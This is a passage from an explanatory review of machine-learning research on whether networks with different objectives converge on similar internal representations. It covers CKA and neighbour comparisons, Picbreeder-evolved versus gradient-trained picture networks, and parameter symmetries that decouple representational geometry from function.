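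Rankings of model pairs by similarity mostly carried over between the 23 collections of images. For example, if model P has a CKA similarity of 0.8 with Q and 0.5 with R on everyday photographs, the values might fall to 0.6 and 0.3 on photographs of flowers, but P would still be more similar to Q than to R. The consistency of the rankings depended on the training objective. It was highest among self-supervised models and lowest between image-text models and models trained with labels. Architecture had little effect on consistency, and model size had a small effect.

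The image-text models were the most similar to each other as a group, while the self-supervised models differed more from each other, but in a stable way. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie a representation to particular categories, which may not suit other kinds of pictures. They also note that they took the self-supervised models' representations from a different kind of layer, which may be further from the training task.

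The effect of the objective is also hard to separate from the effect of the training data in this comparison. Only image-text models had trained on the largest collections, and no image-text model had trained on ImageNet. All the models trained on the larger version of ImageNet used labels. Among models trained on less varied pictures, Ciernik and colleagues found that the training data did noticeably affect consistency.

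Their results also show that strong models do not always have similar representations. On ImageNet, many pairs of models classified the pictures well despite having dissimilar representations, but there were no such pairs on narrower collections, such as flowers. Everyday photographs may allow several successful strategies, for instance because the background often helps identify the object, while telling similar flowers apart may depend on a few specific features.

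### Two contrastive objectives with the same order of distances

Even objectives that reward the same relationships can produce different distances. Shi and colleagues proved this for two contrastive losses in an idealised model with a limited number of possible inputs. One was InfoNCE, the type of loss SimCLR uses, and the other was a spectral contrastive loss. With enough data, if the first gives two inputs a squared distance of D, the second gives them

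2(1 − e^(−D/(2t)))

where t is a constant that controls how strongly similar inputs tend to occur together. For t = 0.5, three pairs of inputs might have these squared distances:

| | InfoNCE | Spectral loss |
|---|---|---|
| Closest pair | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| Middle pair | 1 | 1.26 |
| Furthest pair | 2 | 1.73 |

The order is the same, so every input has the same neighbours in both representations. But the squared distance between the furthest pair is four times that between the closest pair in the first column, and only 2.2 times in the second. The two objectives here therefore lead to the same neighbourhoods but different geometry, so neighbour overlap reaches 1 while CKA stays below 1 however much data the models receive.

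Simulations of the idealised model confirmed the prediction, but only with very large datasets. With about 17 billion examples, 94 of 96 pairs of runs gave the same order for all distances among eight test inputs, whereas no pair did so with about 270 million or fewer.

The prediction failed in real networks. Shi and colleagues trained networks with the two losses on 500,000 small images, and the networks in all 64 pairs differed even in which images were neighbours. After a simple change of scale and offset, fitting the best curve between the two sets of distances removed only 15% of the remaining difference. In 136 pairs of pretrained vision and language models, such a curve explained less than 0.2% of the difference in the typical pair. The theorem shows that the objective can change distances without changing their order, but trained models also differ in the order.

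### The match with the brain

Huh and colleagues suggest that the brain may also converge on the same representation, since brains and models both have to extract structure from images and sounds. A model can match the brain because of similar data as well as a similar objective, so a useful comparison has to vary one factor at a time. Colin Conwell and colleagues did this for vision models, comparing how architecture, objective and training images affect the match with human visual cortex. Huh and colleagues cite this work as finding that training data play a large role.

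*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that if brains share the representation that language models converge on, the factors that push models towards it should also make them more like the brain. This prediction is about much more general models than Yang and colleagues' reward-trained model, which judged grammar well but did not significantly match brain activity.

### What would the shared representation represent?

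*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations from different modalities align but argues that Huh and colleagues never define what those representations converge to. They describe reality as a probability distribution over events, which is not itself a representation. The objection is fair to the hypothesis as generally worded, but the idealised proof does define an endpoint, the table of dot products determined by how often events occur together. The hypothesis still lacks an equally definite endpoint for a world in which captions leave things out.

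Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that similarity between models cannot show what their representations are about. They use a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a pattern of activity appears whenever a system sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. The pattern could stand for dogs, with occasional mistakes, or for either a dog or a badly lit horse. How often the pattern appears with each animal does not show which of these it stands for.

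Two models that both confuse horses with dogs in poor light would have high neighbour overlap because they share the mistake. Agreement is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, especially when models learn from similar data. Landau and Keren propose examining how later parts of a model use a representation and how that use contributes to the model's successes and failures. They allow for a more modest version of the hypothesis, in which models share a statistical description of their observations. Their objection does not apply to this version.

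### Shared attributes and different weights

In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) suggest why models agree more on neighbours than on distances. In their account, every input has a small set of attributes, and its representation is roughly a weighted sum of one vector per attribute, plus noise. The attributes are the same for every model, but their weights depend on the model's architecture, training data and objective.

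If the attribute vectors are nearly at right angles, the similarity between two inputs comes mainly from the attributes they share. Suppose a tiger shares four attributes with a lion and one with a lorry, and each shared attribute adds between 1 and 2 to the similarity, depending on the model. The tiger's similarity to the lion is then between 4 and 8, and its similarity to the lorry is between 1 and 2. The tiger is closer to the lion in every model, but the lion's similarity could be anywhere from two to eight times the lorry's.

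The same account can explain why representations differ in their details. A red circle shares one attribute with a red square and one with a blue circle, so which of the two is closer to it depends only on the weights, as in networks A and B. Likewise, a photograph of a car may share its angle with one picture and its make with another.

Bangachev and colleagues found support for the account by converting representations into sparse features, where each input activates only a few features from a large set. These features often matched better between vision and language models than the original representations did. If the account is right, noise should also be smaller for common inputs. Consistent with this, language models and text-embedding models agreed more closely on frequent words than on rare ones.

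On this evidence, networks trained on different objectives are most likely to share broad categories and the neighbourhoods those categories produce. The relative sizes of distances and the emphasis on each feature depend on the objective, as do the last layers, where Grigg and colleagues found that contrastive and supervised networks diverged. The evidence on fine neighbourhoods is mixed. DINOv2 and CLIP share many of them despite different objectives, while Shi and colleagues' two contrastive losses produced different ones from the same pictures. Differences between vision and language models cannot settle whether fine neighbourhoods depend on the objective, because those models also differ in their data.

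## Networks with the same output and different internal structure

A network's objective can affect both its output and its representations. To isolate differences in representation, *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares the internal structure of pairs of small networks that draw almost exactly the same picture. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. The other learned by gradient descent to copy the finished picture.

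### How a small network draws a skull

Each network draws one picture. It takes a pixel's x and y coordinates, its distance from the centre and a constant as inputs, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network once for every pixel produces the whole picture.

The hidden units use several functions, including sine waves and the bell curve 2exp(−x²) − 1. The bell curve gives 0.56 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, so a pattern that depends on x only through this function has left and right halves that mirror each other.

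Picbreeder showed a visitor 15 pictures at a time. When the visitor picked one or more, an evolutionary program called NEAT made new versions by randomly changing the networks that generated them. NEAT started with very small networks and occasionally added units or connections. Visitors could publish a picture for others to develop further, and many interesting pictures came from ancestors that looked nothing like them.

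Kumar and colleagues rewrote each evolved network as a layered network that performs the same computation. They then trained the same layered design from random weights for 100,000 steps to match the evolved picture at 256 by 256 pixels. The evolved network's weights were therefore one possible solution for gradient descent, but training reproduced the skull with different weights.

### Looking at hidden units and changing single weights

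The network's only input is a position, so a hidden unit's activity across all positions also forms a picture. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, most units show irregular patches, and the left and right halves match only at the output.

Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, changing one weight opens the skull's mouth, and changing another makes it wink. In the trained network, changing weights produces meaningless distortions. The researchers chose which examples to print but published the results for every weight.

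"Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning" calls the trained network's structure a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means separate parts of the network handle the same regularity, and "entangled" means parts that should be independent interfere with each other. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which handles each regularity once and keeps independent features apart.

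The function y = |x|, which Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, use as a test case, can illustrate the difference. Here are two ways to compute it:

y = k [max(0, x) + max(0, −x)]

y = k₁ max(0, x) + k₂ max(0, −x)

When k, k₁ and k₂ all equal 1, the two versions have identical outputs. In the first version, changing k changes the slope on both sides. The second version is fractured, because k₁ and k₂ must change by the same amount to keep the two sides alike.

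A network can also look disorganised just because its features do not line up with single units. Kumar and colleagues therefore plotted the principal components of each layer and changed groups of weights in random directions. The trained skull network looked slightly more regular in its principal components, but the evolved networks were still much better organised in both tests. Networks trained with a single, standard type of hidden unit were disorganised too. All these comparisons rely on judging pictures by eye.

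### Did the missing target make the difference?

Picbreeder had no fixed target, but its visitors still exerted selection by choosing among randomly altered copies of networks based on their pictures. A network whose copies mostly produced distorted pictures gave visitors little to develop, so this process favoured networks whose pictures stay coherent when their weights change. Kumar and colleagues' weight test measures this property. Gradient descent lacked this selection pressure because its loss depended only on the finished picture.

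Kumar and colleagues accept part of this. They write that people "naturally optimize for many different objectives", and they regard the selection of adaptable networks as a strength of open-ended search. The comparison is therefore between many changing human preferences and one fixed target, not between having an objective and having none.

The two networks also developed the skull image differently. Symmetry appeared among the evolved network's ancestors between the 20th and 36th rounds of selection, and a face appeared before anything that looked like a skull. Later networks could build on both. Kumar and colleagues consider this order fundamental and think starting with small networks probably helped too.

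A 2011 experiment by Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley is better evidence against the suggestion that NEAT itself made the difference. They ran NEAT without human guidance, using finished Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets, and the resulting networks had significantly more units and connections than the originals. This suggests that having a fixed target matters, but network size is only indirect evidence of disorganisation, and the experiment also removed the influence of people's preference for regular pictures. Training a network by gradient descent on each of the skull's ancestors in turn would help to separate the effect of the sequence of pictures from that of the search method.

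Kumar and colleagues analysed only pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple in detail. They cite a wider 2018 study of Picbreeder that found similar organisation to be common. However, all these pictures come from Picbreeder, where people bred them with this kind of network, so each is known to have a compact solution, which a photograph might not have.

### Measuring the structure and changing it

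Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, replaced judgement by eye with a score. They changed each non-zero weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. The score is the share of weights for which the model answered yes. It measures robustness more than meaningful control, since a weight also counts if changing it has no effect.

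Researchers first kept the wiring of an evolved network, randomised its other weights and trained it on the fixed picture. Some runs produced partly organised units, often with left-right symmetry. The researchers also tried to recover a suitable wiring from ordinary trained networks. Whenever two units in a layer had very similar activity, they removed one and continued training. Three standard ways of removing weights scored 0 on all three pictures at the same final size. The new method scored at least 0.05 on the skull and 0.07 on the other two, and scored higher with better optimisers. Gradient descent with a fixed target can therefore produce some of this organisation if the network has the right connections and depth.

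In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, who include two of Kumar's co-authors, changed the objective instead. They added a second network that tries to compress and reconstruct the first network's hidden activity:

loss = task error + λ × reconstruction error

where λ sets the strength of the second term. In one version, the second network has to squeeze each unit's whole activity map through a layer of two units, so regular maps give a lower error. The researchers rescale the maps first, so the network cannot reduce this error just by weakening its activity. With this loss, gradient descent produced butterfly networks with more symmetrical units, though not with every random seed.

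They also trained a transformer on half of the 9,312 division problems in arithmetic modulo 97. With an ordinary penalty on large weights, it typically needed 98,000 steps to solve the other half. Adding the new loss reduced this to between 8,000 and 48,000 steps, depending on the version. Some versions also helped when the second network kept its random starting weights, so part of the benefit may come from restricting activity to a few dimensions. The step counts don't include the computation used to train the second network.

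Sheppard and colleagues conclude that open-ended search may not be necessary for well-organised representations. Their method keeps a fixed target and adds an objective that favours regularity.

Lehman and Stanley tested whether a network's internal structure affects later learning. They trained networks to change part of a picture and then change it back, repeated this 30 times, and checked for damage to the rest of the picture. The evolved networks showed less damage than ordinary trained ones when the change suited their structure, such as opening the skull's mouth. When the change was an X painted on one side of the skull, all the networks deteriorated badly.

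The suitable changes came from varying the evolved networks' own weights, which could have given those networks an advantage. Lehman and Stanley therefore used an image-editing model to create two new changes to the skull. The evolved network again held up better, but its average pixel error became lower only after 26 to 67 rounds. Some other generated changes worked less well.

The test detects entanglement better than fracture. In the second formula for |x|, training only on positive x would change k₁ but not k₂. Changing the slope for positive x and then restoring it would therefore not damage the output for negative x, even though the network handles the two sides separately.

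Adding spare units to the evolved networks increased the damage in every test. Lehman and Stanley suggest that gradient descent uses these units to build new features that do not follow the existing organisation.

### The extension to large models

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have similar problems, but their evidence comes mostly from behaviour. GPT-3, a model from 2020, added pencils, pens and erasers correctly in three out of three trials, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. They see this as evidence that the model uses separate procedures for the same calculation. However, it could also make these mistakes if it used a single procedure that animal words disrupt.

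GPT-4 solved the problem with every kind of object. Kumar and colleagues say that more data may have unified the calculation, or may have covered more cases while leaving the structure fractured. Either would produce the same correct answers, so the claim about large models remains a conjecture until someone examines the relevant computations inside them.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues that transformers represent independent parts of a situation along directions at right angles to each other. For three parts with ten possible states each, this takes 27 dimensions instead of 1,000. Separate directions would be evidence against one form of entanglement, but the model could still use several procedures for the same calculation.

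### One hidden unit split into two

The two skull networks match on the training pixels but may give different colours outside the picture. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) studies a stricter case, where networks with one hidden layer give the same output for every possible input. It examines parameter symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the network's function unchanged. These changes can add, duplicate or rescale features in the hidden layer.

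The coloured shapes show how this works. Let colour be 1 for red and 0 for blue, and shape be 1 for a circle and 0 for a square. One hidden unit computes max(0, colour), another computes max(0, shape), and the output adds them. Now replace the colour unit with two copies and adjust their weights so that their combined effect on the output stays the same:

| Colour units | Incoming weight of each | Outgoing weight of each | Squared distance, red circle to red square | Squared distance, red circle to blue circle |
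|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Two | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |

Apart from rounding in the last row, all four networks compute the same function. But the red circle's nearest neighbour is the red square in the second row and the blue circle in the third. A spare unit with an outgoing weight of zero lets the internal structure vary even more, because the unit can respond to anything without affecting the output.

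Theiss and colleagues prove that this freedom can make RSA scores almost arbitrary. Their result covers networks whose units compute max(0, input), as here, and generally applies when there are no more test pictures than pixels per picture. With enough spare units, such a network can reach a correlation close to 1 or −1 with any given table of similarities without changing its function. For n pictures, n(n − 1)/2 − 1 spare units are enough, which is 4,559 for 96 pictures. The proof does not show that training finds such networks.

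### How efficiency can restore the link

A preference for small weights can remove this freedom. Suppose the colour unit has any number of copies, with incoming weights wᵢ and outgoing weights aᵢ, all positive. To keep the function the same, the products wᵢaᵢ must add up to 1. The sum of the squared weights then satisfies

Σ(wᵢ² + aᵢ²) ≥ 2Σwᵢaᵢ = 2

The minimum of 2 requires wᵢ = aᵢ for every copy, so Σwᵢ² must equal 1. This sum is also the squared distance between the red and blue circles, so at the minimum that distance is 1 however many copies there are, as in the first and last rows of the table. The second and third rows have a higher total of 2.5. Units that do not affect the output disappear, because their weights only add to the total.

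Theiss and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions, networks with the same output and the smallest possible weights all have the same geometry. How much each feature affects this geometry depends on how much it contributes to the output. Penalties on large weights push training toward the smallest weights, but ordinary training may not reach them.

Theiss and colleagues point out that larger models also have more ways to implement each function, so harder tasks alone cannot explain why capable models would converge.

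Efficiency may still not produce the organisation that Kumar and colleagues found in the evolved skull. They note that the most compressed network for drawing a skull might have no separate controls for opening the mouth or closing an eye, because the picture requires neither movement.
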